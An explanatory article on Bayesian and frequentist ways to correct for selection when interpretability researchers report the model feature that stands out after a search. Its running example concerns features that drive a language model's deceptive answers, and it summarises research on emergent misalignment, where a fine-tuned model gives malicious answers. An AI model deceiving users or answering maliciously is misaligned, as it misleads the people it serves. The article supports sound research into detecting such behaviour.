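# Bayesian and frequentist accounts of explanations selected after inspecting a model

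## Choosing an explanation after looking inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal computations of neural networks to explain what the networks do. They often examine hundreds or thousands of internal parts, see which matter for some behaviour, and report the part that stands out. Statisticians have long known that an estimate chosen for being large probably overestimates the true value, but they disagree about what the person reporting it should do.

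Suppose a team is worried that a language model sometimes gives deceptive answers. The team switches off 1,000 of the model's internal features one at a time, leaving the others on, and records how far the rate of deceptive answers falls on a set of prompts. It then reports that the feature with the largest effect drives the deceptive answers. That statement is an explanation, which here means a claim about what inside a model produces a behaviour. The candidates are the 1,000 such claims the team could have made, one for each feature. Selection is the step in which the team uses the data to choose a claim and then offers the same data as support for it.

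In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why OpenAI's model GPT-4o gives malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on narrowly bad material such as insecure code. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after the training. They then boosted each of these in the original model, scored the answers for malice, and kept ten features. They named the strongest one "toxic persona". They used the same 44 prompts to rank the features and to score them.

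### Features, ablations, probes and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers first tried to interpret single neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so most now work with features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations whose activity predicts a concept and also affects whether the concept appears in the output. In practice, this structure is usually a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons. Researchers often find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that makes a model refuse requests may be only one of several ways the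 model represents refusal.

An ablation switches off part of a network. The simplest version sets the part's activation to zero, but this can push the network into a state far from any it reaches in normal use. The output may then change for reasons unrelated to the part's function, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Mean ablation, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines formally, instead holds the activation at its average over a set of inputs. If ablating a feature makes the behaviour disappear, the feature was necessary for it under the conditions tested. On other inputs, another feature might compensate, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Wang and colleagues used the opposite intervention, steering, which adds the feature's direction to the activations to see whether the behaviour appears.

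A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, since the model may never use it. An ablation can show that a part of the model matters, but not what that part does. The measured effect also includes how the rest of the network responds, because later components can partly compensate for a missing one, to a degree that varies between inputs.

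The statistical problem is the same whether an explanation concerns a single feature or a circuit, which is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a task.

### Why the finding is an estimate

Uncertainty arises even though the team can read every number in the model and repeat any run. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that nobody has this level of access to a biological brain. For a single prompt, the team can calculate the exact effect of an ablation on the model's output probabilities by running the network with and without the part and subtracting one result from the other.

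The claim "this feature drives deceptive answers" is about prompts in general, but the team has only a sample of them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the target as the expected effect over the whole distribution of inputs, which researchers estimate by averaging over a finite set. The more the effect varies from input to input, the further this average can be from the true value, and the effect varies a lot. In the small language model GPT-2, the exact effects of individual connections had a standard deviation across inputs of about half their mean. With a fast approximation that researchers use because exact calculation takes too much computation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues also redrew the prompts at random and reran entire circuit searches, in three models and on three tasks.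 On average, two circuits found this way shared 56% of their combined connections.

Wang and colleagues' study had further sources of noise, since the model's answers vary from one run to the next and a second model graded them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats every explanation as an inference from finite records of a computation, one that needs a stated uncertainty. (Its title refers to a brain-scanning study that found "activity" in a dead fish; interpretability methods have likewise returned plausible explanations for networks with random weights.)

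### The 1,000 features in numbers

Write θ_j for the true effect of feature j, meaning the average effect the team would find if it could use every relevant prompt, and y_j for the effect it measures. The example assumes

y_j ~ N(θ_j, 1), independently for j = 1, …, 1,000.

Each measurement thus follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true effect, with a standard deviation of 1. The unit is the typical size of the error, called the standard error. For example, if the change on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the team uses 400 prompts, the average change has a standard error of 20/√400 = 1 percentage point. An effect of 3 then means three percentage points fewer deceptive answers.

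Suppose also that the true effects follow a N(0, 0.5²) distribution. About 95% of them lie between −1 and 1, and for half the features, switching off that feature makes the model slightly worse. The variance of the measurements is 0.25 from the true effects plus 1 from noise, so their standard deviation is √1.25, or 1.118. The largest of 1,000 independent normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected largest measurement is 3.24 × 1.118 = 3.62. The example uses y = 3.62 as the winning measurement so that the team's luck is typical for such a search.

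Treating the tests as independent is a simplification. When a team tests every feature on the same prompts, an odd batch of prompts shifts many measurements together. Features also overlap. For example, the persona features that Wang and colleagues compared pointed in more similar directions than random features did.

A frequentist summarises a measurement with a confidence interval, a range computed by a fixed rule. Frequentists justify the rule by its coverage, the share of repeated uses in which the range contains the true value. For any single feature the team named in advance, the rule "measurement plus or minus 1.96" has 95% coverage. Applied to the winning feature, it gives 3.62 ± 1.96, or 1.66 to 5.58. This is a face-value analysis because it treats the winning feature as if the team had never looked at the other 999.

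A Bayesian begins with a prior, a probability distribution for θ_j before the measurement. The likelihood is the probability of the team's measurement under each possible value of θ_j. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, the probability distribution for θ_j after the measurement. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. If the prior is flat, favouring no value over another, the credible interval for the winner is 1.66 to 5.58, the same as the face-value confidence interval. However, the 95% is now the probability that this one feature's θ_j lies in the range, rather than the success rate of a procedure. A prior concentrated near zero gives a much lower interval.

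### The winner's curse

A feature can come first out of 1,000 because its true effect is large or because noise raised its measurement. In the example, the noise has twice the standard deviation of the true effects, so it accounts for 1/1.25, or four fifths, of the variance in the measurements. Averaged over many such searches, noise also accounts for four fifths of the top measurement, or 2.90 of the 3.62, and the true effect accounts for the other 0.72. Even the largest true effect among the 1,000 features averages only 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62, just below the bottom of the face-value interval. If no feature had any effect, the top measurement would still average 3.24, which a team could easily mistake for a discovery.

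Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to exceed its true value. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated the same kind of selection by drawing independent normal measurements and reporting the largest. With no signal, 90% intervals that ignored the selection contained the true value in fewer than 1% of 2,000 simulated data sets. The figure rose to 78% with a medium signal and 89% with a strong one, because a strong enough true effect almost always produces the largest estimate. The severity of the winner's curse therefore depends on the size of the true effects relative to the noise, which the team usually does not know.

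Checking intervals across all effects does not reveal the errors that selection causes. In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2008) simulated 100,000 effects, most of them close to zero, and found that unadjusted 95% intervals covered 95.1% of the true values. Among the 932 effects that a standard screening procedure selected as interesting, the intervals covered 65.4%, so misses were about seven times as common as in the full list. This lower figure measures selective coverage, which counts only cases where a claim is selected and reported.

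### Three ways to select

The 1,000-feature team chooses from a list of candidates that existed before the measurements, and it can state its selection rule, which is to report the largest. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, express such a rule as a function that gives, for each possible data set, the probability that the analyst reports on a particular quantity. Anyone with that function can calculate how the search affects the estimates. Statisticians who turn to neural networks naturally start with such cases, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) proposes methods for testing many hypotheses at once when researchers screen thousands of neurons.

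A team can also run several analyses and report only some of them. It may study a single feature but try zero ablation and mean ablation, two sets of prompts and three ways of scoring deception, then publish the most striking of the twelve results. Rasines and Young distinguish this from the preference for interesting quantities. Here the quantity stays the same, and the published reports overstate it because the less striking results went unpublished. Such choices can change a finding substantially. In one of Méloux and colleagues' tests, on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, changing two settings produced a circuit that differed greatly from the median circuit across settings, with the two sharing under 9% of their combined connections.

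Ordinary tuning has the same structure, with no intent to mislead. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a similar search on openly available models, including two with dictionaries of about 131,000 features each. The researchers tried extra steering strengths on promising features and chose the strength that produced misaligned answers most often, with at most 10% of answers incoherent. A score reported at that strength is therefore the result of two selections, first among features and then among a smaller number of strengths.

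Finally, researchers can invent the explanation after seeing the data. The features in Wang and colleagues' search had only numbers until the team read the texts that activated them most. Feature 10 responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the team named it "toxic persona". The team had a list of 1,000 features but no list of possible descriptions, so nobody can count the other names that the same texts might have suggested. Sharkey and colleagues treat this order of work as normal in reverse engineering, where researchers break the network into components, hypothesize what each one does, and then test the hypotheses. It introduces selection when researchers test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, whom Neufeld and colleagues quote, complained in 1949 that researchers did this constantly.

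Frequentists hold that the reported uncertainty must account for the search, for instance through a corrected interval, because selection changes the distribution of the reported results (*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, 2025). Bayesians who follow the statistician Philip Dawid (1994, quoted by Rasines and Young) hold that a correct posterior needs no further correction because it already takes in all the data, including whatever made the selected explanation stand out.

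## The frequentist position and its ways of controlling error after a search

A frequentist who reports a 95% interval claims that the procedure behind it produces intervals containing the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever the true effects are. The team does not know those effects, and a guarantee based on a guess about them would fail if the guess were bad. The procedure includes the search, because with different prompts a different feature would probably have ranked first and the team would have written about that one instead. So the relevant coverage rate is how often ablating 1,000 features and reporting an interval for the one with the largest measured effect gives an interval that contains that feature's true effect.

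Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) state the principle in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*: "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." They imagine laboratories that each measure one quantity, with a standard error of 1, and test it only if the measurement lies beyond ±1. The usual test declares an effect when the measurement lies beyond ±1.96. For a quantity with no true effect, the chance of a false alarm is still 5% if we include the cases where the laboratory doesn't run the test. But among the tests laboratories run on such quantities, 16% give false alarms. Raising the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.41 reduces this rate to 5%.

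### How the winner's interval loses its coverage

The face-value interval for the winning feature ran from 1.66 to 5.58. Suppose no feature has any effect. The winner's interval then contains the true value, zero, only if the largest of the 1,000 measurements is below 1.96. A single measurement stays below 1.96 with probability 0.975, so all 1,000 do with probability 0.975^1000, or about 1 in 100 billion. Banerjee (2026), in *A Leakage Bound for Confidence Sets after Black-Box Selection*, applies the same formula to a search over only 50 options and gets 28% coverage, which his simulation confirms.

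In the running example, where the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner's face-value interval contains the true value in about 4% of searches. On average, 950 of the 1,000 intervals contain their true values, but the winner's is nearly always one of the 50 or so that don't.

### Intervals that hold for every candidate at once

The oldest way to control this error is the Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one of 1,000 intervals misses its true value cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of missing. If each interval has a 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 chance of missing, all 1,000 contain their true values with probability at least 95%. For a normally distributed measurement, each interval must then extend 4.06 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. The selected feature's interval becomes 3.62 ± 4.06, or −0.44 to 7.68. This includes zero, so the team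 cannot claim from these data that the feature drives deceptive answers.

Because all the intervals hold simultaneously, the team can choose among them however it likes. It can take the largest effect, pick the feature whose top-activating texts look most sinister, or follow a hunch it could never write down. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) builds a general method on this property for regression, where an analyst predicts an outcome from several variables and often uses the data to decide which variables to keep. The meaning of a variable's coefficient depends on which other variables are in the model, so p variables give rise to p·2^(p−1) different coefficients, or 5,120 for ten variables. The method widens the intervals until those for all these coefficients hold simultaneously. They remain valid whether the analyst selects variables automatically, chooses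 them after looking at a plot, or later drops one because it is too expensive to collect.

The width of the intervals depends on how the variables are correlated. As the number of variables p grows, the width can increase as slowly as √(log p) or as fast as √p. Narrower intervals cannot give an equally general guarantee. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) shows that inference after an arbitrary selection is equivalent to simultaneous inference. If a selection rule picks a wrong interval whenever one exists, the selected interval is correct only when every interval is correct.

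Critics reply that nobody can say which candidates belong to the family. An earlier screen may have selected the 1,000 features, as in Wang and colleagues' study. The team may have tried a dozen ways of scoring deception, and other teams may have searched the same model. The size of the family can change the conclusion. With a measurement of 3.62, the Bonferroni interval excludes zero if the family has up to 169 candidates and includes it if there are more.

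A team loses relatively little by overcounting the analyses in a family. Twelve analyses of each of the 1,000 features would raise the multiplier only from 4.06 to 4.60, and a family of a million would raise it to 5.45. But the team still has to decide which analyses belong in the family, and a researcher who invents an explanation after seeing the data may have no list to count.

Fithian and colleagues extend the objection to familywise corrections in general. If each laboratory measures a single quantity, each has a family of one and no correction to make, yet the published results can still be full of errors caused by selection. They would instead control the error rate for each claim separately, counting only the occasions when someone chooses to test it. They prove that if every group does this, the long-run rate of false alarms among the true nulls tested across the discipline also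 stays below 5%, even if the groups don't coordinate. However, this approach requires knowing how each claim came to be tested.

### Controlling the share of wrong claims

A team that plans to follow up many features may be willing to accept a few errors. It can then control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among those it reports, counted as zero when it reports none. To keep this rate at or below 5% across 1,000 features, the team can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It computes a p-value for each feature, which is the probability of a measurement at least this far from zero if the feature has no effect. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is at most k × 0.05/1,000, and reports the first k features.

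The winner's p-value is 0.0003, six times the cutoff of 0.00005 for a feature that has to qualify alone. If five other features had p-values about as small, the cutoff would rise to 6 × 0.00005 = 0.0003 and the winner would qualify. But in the running example only about one feature in 1,000 lies that far from zero, so the procedure would usually leave the winner out.

Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the idea to intervals in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters* (2005). Their false coverage rate is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. To keep it below 5% when the measurements are independent, a team that reports R features out of m gives each an interval at level 1 − 0.05R/m. In Yekutieli's simulation, 4.6% of the adjusted intervals missed the true value.

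For the winning feature, the adjusted interval depends on how many others the team reports alongside it:

| Features reported | Multiplier | Interval for the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.06 | −0.44 to 7.68 |
| 10 | 3.48 | 0.14 to 7.10 |
| 100 | 2.81 | 0.81 to 6.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.96 | 1.66 to 5.58 |

A team that reports only the winner gets the Bonferroni interval. If it also reports the next nine features, the winner's interval narrows enough to exclude zero, although the team has learned nothing new about the winner. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) criticises this incentive to select as much as possible, which gives the analyst both more intervals and narrower ones.

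The arithmetic is correct, but the guarantee applies to the average over the list. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) finds that such intervals cover the highest-ranked effects too rarely and the middling ones too often. This is tolerable if the team reports the whole list, but not if it headlines the top feature. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a version of the approach, based on e-values as the measure of evidence, that controls the false coverage rate even if the analyst doesn't know the selection rule and sees only which claims survived.

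### Conditioning on the selection

Bonferroni intervals can also reach their stated coverage on average while falling short for some winning candidates. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a search in which one candidate had a true effect of 4 and the rest had none, and gave the winner a 90% Bonferroni interval. Overall, 98% of these intervals contained the true value, but only 81% did when the search wrongly picked a candidate with no effect, so the analyst was overconfident in those cases. Neufeld and colleagues therefore want selective coverage to reach the stated level for each claim separately, though they acknowledge that other statisticians are content with overall coverage.

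To get selective coverage, one works out how the measurement behaves on the occasions when the team reports the feature. Let f(y; θ) be the probability density of measuring y when the true effect is θ, and let p(y) be the selection rule, the probability that the team reports the feature after measuring y. The density for measuring y and then reporting the feature is the product f(y; θ)p(y). Adding this up over all possible measurements gives the total probability of a report:

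φ(θ) = ∫ f(u; θ) p(u) du.

Write S for the event that the team reports the feature. Dividing the product by the total gives the distribution of the measurement among reported cases:

f(y | S; θ) = f(y; θ) p(y) / φ(θ).

Some Bayesians treat the same expression as a likelihood, while frequentists use it to build an interval containing every value of θ under which the actual measurement would not be extreme.

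Suppose the runner-up measured 3.40. With the other 999 measurements held fixed, the team reports the winning feature only if it measures above 3.40, so p(y) jumps from 0 to 1 at that point. The conditional distribution is a normal curve with everything below 3.40 cut off and the remainder scaled up to a total probability of 1. A reported measurement would be 3.62 or lower 2.5% of the time if θ were 5.1, and 3.62 or higher 2.5% of the time if θ were −13.2, so the 95% interval runs from −13.2 to 5.1.

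*Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2013) derives cut-off normal distributions of this kind for the lasso, a regression method that selects variables by setting many coefficients to exactly zero. It also proves that intervals with selective coverage control the false coverage rate. Lee and colleagues disagree with Benjamini and Yekutieli, who had thought conditioning too conservative, and say that it gives reasonable intervals in a wide variety of situations.

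The close race above is not one of them. An effect of −13 would mean that switching the feature off adds thirteen percentage points of deceptive answers, in a model where nearly all true effects lie within one point of zero. The interval extends that far because conditioning prevents the team from using the feature's win as evidence, leaving only the margin by which it exceeded the threshold, 0.22. A feature with a true effect of −13 would almost never exceed the threshold. If it did, its margin would average about 0.06 and would be 0.22 or more about one time in forty, so a margin of 0.22 cannot rule out an effect of −13.

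A larger margin over the runner-up makes the interval much narrower. With the runner-up at 3.00 the interval is −2.5 to 5.5, and with the runner-up at 2.00 it is 0.9 to 5.6, which is close to the face-value interval. But roughly half of all searches like the running example would end with a gap of 0.22 or less. In those cases the objection that conditional intervals can be uselessly wide is right, and Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that their expected width is infinite. The method is also fragile because it relies on the far tail of the normal curve. Fithian and colleagues warn that a normal approximation good enough for an ordinary test may be poor after conditioning.

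### Holding some information back

The interval collapses because the search has used up most of the information about the winner. Sample splitting prevents this by setting some data aside before the search. Suppose the team has 400 prompts, ranks the features on 200 of them, and computes an ordinary interval for the winner on the other 200. Nothing in the second half influenced the choice, so the interval has its full selective coverage, however informally the team explored the first half. Fithian and colleagues note that even a non-expert can see why this works.

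In the example, splitting the prompts in half lowers the chance of detecting a real effect and worsens the choice of feature. Half the prompts give a standard error of √2, or 1.41, so the interval extends 2.77 on each side rather than 1.96. If the chosen feature has a true effect of 3, the interval has a 56% chance of excluding zero, compared with 85% for a feature named in advance and measured on all the prompts. Noise accounts for eight ninths of the variance in the first-half measurements, and the chosen feature's true effect averages 0.54, compared with 0.72 when the team ranks the features on all 400 prompts.

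Splitting requires separate observations to divide. If the team has kept only one average per feature, it can use data thinning, which splits the number itself. For a measurement y with a standard error of 1, the team draws a random number ζ from N(0, 0.25) and forms two new measurements:

y₁ = y/2 + ζ and y₂ = y/2 − ζ.

The covariance between y₁ and y₂ is 0.25 from the shared y minus 0.25 from the opposite signs of ζ, which is zero. Because y₁ and y₂ are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent. The team selects using y₁ and computes the interval from y₂. Doubling either one gives an estimate of θ with a variance of 2, the same as from half the prompts, so thinning loses as much precision as an even split. Thinning also requires the team to know the standard error of y, since noise of the wrong size would leave y₁ and y₂ correlated. *Inference after selection on randomized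 p-values* (Perry and Witten, 2026) gives an analogous method for readers who have only p-values.

Both methods discard some information. Once the first half of the data has been used to select a feature, whatever else it shows about that feature goes unused. Fithian and colleagues propose an alternative, data carving, which selects a feature using part of the data and then computes the interval from all of it, conditional on that selection. They show that carving is more powerful than splitting. The calculation is harder, though, and Neufeld and colleagues report that software for it is not readily available.

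Recent work attacks the width problem by making the choice itself slightly random. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, hold a lottery in which a candidate's chance of being chosen rises exponentially with its measurement:

P(choose j) ∝ exp(y_j / (τs)),

where s is the spread of the measurements and τ sets the amount of randomness. As τ approaches zero, the lottery always picks the top candidate. The team first decides how far, on average, the chosen measurement may fall short of the largest, in units of s. Dividing that budget by the logarithm of the number of candidates gives a safe τ. The team wrote the rules of the lottery, so it knows p(y) exactly, and the curve now rises smoothly where it used to jump. A narrow win no longer wipes out the information.

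In the running example, a budget of one unit gives τ = 1/ln 1,000 = 0.145. The feature at 3.62 then has a probability of about two-thirds of being chosen, and the runner-up at 3.40 about one-sixth. If the lottery picks the top feature, its conditional interval runs from roughly −3 to 5 instead of −13 to 5. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulation, the older cut-off intervals were about six times as long as theirs (496% longer). Selecting by lottery worked nearly as well as taking the top candidates outright. Splitting the sample in half gave intervals of similar length to the lottery's but much poorer choices.

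This answers the complaint about absurd intervals well, but it doesn't make up for weak data. An interval from −3 to 5 is still about as long as the Bonferroni interval, and we learn little from it about a feature whose measured effect is probably mostly noise. The team must also agree to the lottery before selecting a feature and accept that it will sometimes pass over the one they like best.

### Searches too informal to model

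Conditioning on the full data requires a written selection rule, and many searches have none. A researcher ablates a feature, looks at the answers, gets an idea for another feature to test on the same prompts, and repeats this for weeks. Computer scientists call this adaptive data analysis, and they study how far results can be from the truth when each question may depend on earlier results.

*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) gives the main error bounds for questions whose answers are averages over n observations. If the analyst fixes k questions in advance, the worst error grows like √(log k / n). If even one round of questions depends on earlier answers, it can grow like √(k/n). For 400 questions, √(log k) is about 2.4 and √k is 20, before constants. Adding calibrated noise to every answer reduces √k to the fourth root of k, or about 4.5, because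 the analyst learns less about the quirks of the sample from noisy answers.

The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies this idea to data set aside for checking. An ordinary holdout protects a researcher only once, because a new hypothesis prompted by its answer is not independent of the holdout data. With the reusable version, the researcher explores one data set freely and queries the holdout only through a program, which compares the answers from the two data sets. If they roughly agree, the program returns the exploration set's answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the holdout's answer with noise added. The holdout therefore becomes less reliable as a check mainly when the researcher has been overfitting. Liu and colleagues describe this technique and plain splitting as suited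 to analyses with few rounds of adaptation. In their experiment with 400 rounds, adding noise to the answers reduced the error.

A bound from Russo and Zou (2016) needs no description of the search at all. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, applies it to the kind of search considered here. If each estimate has a standard error of σ, the average overestimate in the reported result satisfies

bias ≤ σ√(2I),

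where I is the mutual information between the choice and the data, a measure of how much one could learn about the data from knowing which candidate the team chose. If the team chose on other grounds, I is zero and there is no selection bias. A choice among 1,000 options can carry at most ln 1,000 = 6.91 units of information, so with σ = 1 the bias is at most √(2 × 6.91) = 3.72. When all effects are zero and the team takes the largest measurement, the actual bias is 3.24, so here the bound is fairly tight. If the data only settled a choice between two features the team had already picked out, the limit would be 1.18. The bound thus gives a ceiling on the exaggeration even for a search that followed no rule, provided that someone can limit the number of things the team might have reported.

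A bound on average bias does not supply an interval. Banerjee's leakage bound is about intervals directly. If the ordinary interval misses a fixed target with probability at most α, then after any selection, by a person or a proprietary program, the probability of a miss is at most

α + √(I/2).

With a free choice among 1,000 features, √(I/2) can reach 1.86, and the bound then guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. To keep the total below 10% when α is 5%, the choice may carry no more than 0.005 of the 6.91 units of information available. As Banerjee says, the result is useful for designing a search beforehand, not for correcting one afterwards.

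In one such design, the searcher sees only a noisy version of the results. In Banerjee's simulation with 50 zero effects, adding noise five times as large as the standard error before the selection raised the coverage of the winner's ordinary interval from 28% to 93%. His formula gives a very loose guarantee for that much noise, only that the interval misses less than about 75% of the time. The simulation also doesn't measure the main drawback of adding noise, which is that it makes the selection almost random. This does no harm when there are no true effects to find, but it would do a lot of harm to a team looking for the feature behind deceptive answers.

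To learn whether the first team's feature matters, a second team has to measure that feature on prompts that played no part in choosing it. Repeating the whole search on new prompts can mislead, as Biau shows. If no feature has any effect, each team's top measurement will still be close to 3.24, with a standard deviation of only 0.35, compared with 1 for a feature named in advance. The two teams will report very similar effects because both searched, even though they will agree on the feature only one time in a thousand.

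## The Bayesian position that a correct posterior needs no correction

A Bayesian asks what the team should believe about the feature it found, given its measurements, rather than how its procedure would perform over repeated searches. Philip Dawid concluded in his 1994 paper *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference* that a correctly computed posterior for the winning feature is the same as if the team had named that feature in advance.

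### Dawid's argument

*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) quotes Dawid's starting point that posterior distributions are "already fully conditioned on the data". In the running example, the data are all 1,000 measurements. Those measurements and the rule "report the largest" determine which feature the team reports. So once the team has conditioned on the measurements, learning which feature it selected adds no information.

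Bayes' theorem gives the same result. Write θ for the true effects, y for the measurements, π(θ) for the prior and f(y | θ) for the likelihood. As before, p(y) is the selection rule and S is the event that the team reports the feature. Then

p(θ | y, S) = π(θ) f(y | θ) p(y) / ∫ π(t) f(y | t) p(y) dt = p(θ | y).

The factor p(y) has the same value in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The frequentist conditional calculation also divides by φ(θ), the probability of a report, which changes with θ and so doesn't cancel.

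The cancellation holds only if the analyst has the full data, the prior and likelihood are right, and the selection rule carries no further information about θ.

*Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) shows that selection can change an estimate when the analyst lacks the full data. In one example, ten treatments have related true effects, with half the variance coming from a shared component, and the noise has four times the variance of the true effects. The largest measured effect is 3.25. An analyst who knows only that number estimates the treatment's true effect at 3.25/5 = 0.65. Learning that it was the largest of ten lowers the estimate to 0.40, because the other nine must have measured less, which suggests that the shared component is small. An analyst who sees all ten measurements already knows which is largest, so being told does not change the estimate.

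Ignoring the selection can also make the estimate too low. This happens when the errors share a component, as when an odd batch of prompts shifts every measurement, and the analyst sees only the winner's measurement. In the running example, effects and errors are both independent across features, so the winner's own measurement is enough to estimate its effect.

The requirement about further information rules out choices that draw on evidence outside y. Suppose the team reports a feature because a colleague recommended it after seeing it matter in a different experiment. That recommendation is evidence about θ, so the team has to include it in the posterior. A random choice adds no information about θ, so the posterior also needs no correction under the lottery that Bakshi and colleagues proposed. Analyses that the team ran but left out of y are a separate problem, because the posterior then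 conditions on only part of the data.

Most of the criticism concerns whether the prior is right. Dawid himself thought the conventional priors were often unreasonable in problems like this one.

### What the winner's posterior looks like

With the prior N(0, 0.5²) and a standard error of 1, the posterior for a feature that measures y is normal, with

mean = 0.25/(0.25 + 1) × y = 0.2y and variance = (0.25 × 1)/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2.

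For the winner at 3.62, the posterior mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is √0.2, or 0.447. The 95% credible interval is 0.72 ± 0.88, or −0.15 to 1.60, which doesn't overlap the face-value interval of 1.66 to 5.58. The team should assign a probability of about 2% to the effect being at least 1.66 and about 95% to it being positive.

The Bonferroni interval stays centred at 3.62 and widens to 8.12. The credible interval is 1.75 wide, and its centre has moved four fifths of the way to zero. This shrinkage corrects for selection by lowering the estimate to the winner's average true effect over repeated searches.

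This calculation doesn't use the number of candidates, so a feature that the team had named in advance would also get a posterior mean of 0.72 if it measured 3.62. Searching makes a measurement this large much more likely to turn up, but it doesn't change what the measurement implies about the feature. Under the example's assumptions, a feature named in advance measures 3.62 or more only about once in 1,700 attempts, while a search over 1,000 features finds such a value about 45% of the time.

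Senn checked this by simulation, with the same ratio of noise to true variance. In each of 1,000 runs he generated ten true effects and measured them. In half the runs he kept one treatment at random, and in the other half he kept the one with the largest measurement. For each half, he fitted a line predicting the true effect from the measurement. The slope should be 0.2, and he got 0.19 for the treatments chosen at random and 0.20 for those with the largest measurements.

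In a later essay, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) explains why the other nine treatments are irrelevant. Anyone who specifies a normal prior with a known mean and variance claims to know as much as they would learn from measuring thousands of other treatments with enormous samples. With that prior, the winner has in effect already been compared with the whole population, so nine noisy measurements add very little.

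A published claim about beauty and the sex of babies illustrates this with real data. In a survey of about 2,000 people, 52% of the babies of "very attractive" parents were girls, compared with 44% for everyone else (p = 0.015). Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, count 20 comparisons that the researcher could have reported, which would lower the Bonferroni cutoff to 0.0025. A Bayesian can use prior information instead of counting comparisons. Earlier research found that real differences in sex ratio are typically less than one percentage point, and an analysis with a fairly loose prior gave only a 58% probability that the effect was positive and estimated its size at well under one point.

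### Calibration among the reported cases

A frequentist may still ask how often such intervals contain the truth. If the true effects are drawn from the prior, 95% credible intervals do so in 95% of reported cases under any selection rule that depends only on the data.

To see why, let m(y) be the overall probability density of the data, averaged over the prior. For each possible y, the interval for the reported feature holds 95% of the posterior probability by construction. The probability that the team makes a report and that its interval is correct is therefore

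∫ m(y) p(y) × 0.95 dy = 0.95 × ∫ m(y) p(y) dy.

The last integral is the probability that the team makes a report, and dividing by it leaves 0.95. The selection rule only changes how much weight each data set gets, and given any data set, the intervals have a 95% chance of being right. The result would still be 0.95 if the team reported the largest effect, or reported nothing unless something exceeded 4. A similar argument shows that the posterior mean is unbiased after any such selection, as García Rasines notes in his *Selective Inference* lectures, so picking the largest of 1,000 posterior means creates no new winner's curse.

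The 95% is an average over true effects drawn from the prior, and it need not hold for any particular effect. García Rasines gives an example in which true effects follow N(0, 1), measurements have a variance of 0.2, and the analyst reports a 90% credible interval only when the measurement is positive. Averaged over the prior, 90% of the reported intervals contain the true effect. But if the true effect is −0.5, the measurement is positive 13% of the time, and only about 57% of the reported intervals contain −0.5. If the true effect is below about −0.67, none of the reported intervals contain it. Such effects seldom produce a report, so they hardly lower the average. Rasines and Young still expect that most Bayesians would find this behaviour too extreme.

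The running example has a similar gap for the kind of feature the team is looking for. Suppose one feature has a true effect of 2. Its credible interval, 0.2y ± 0.88, reaches 2 only if the measurement y is at least 5.62, which happens about once in 7,000 measurements. Under the prior, only about one feature in 30,000 has an effect of 2 or more, so these near-certain failures barely affect the overall 95% coverage. A Bonferroni interval would cover the same feature's effect more than 99% of the time. Which guarantee matters more depends on whether the team cares about its record over many searches or about this one model, which may contain such a feature.

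### Learning the prior from all the candidates

The example supplies the prior N(0, 0.5²), but a real team would need a source for it, and the 999 features it did not select are an obvious one. Empirical Bayes methods, as Efron describes them, assume that the true effects are drawn independently from one hidden prior and estimate that prior from the observed data.

In the simplest version, the team computes the variance of its 1,000 measurements and subtracts 1 for the noise. On average this gives 0.25, with a standard error of 1.25 × √(2/1,000) = 0.056. The estimate will usually fall between 0.14 and 0.36, which puts the winner's posterior mean between 0.45 and 0.96. That whole range is far below the face-value interval. With ten candidates instead of 1,000, the standard error would be about 0.59, and the team would learn almost nothing about the prior from its own data.

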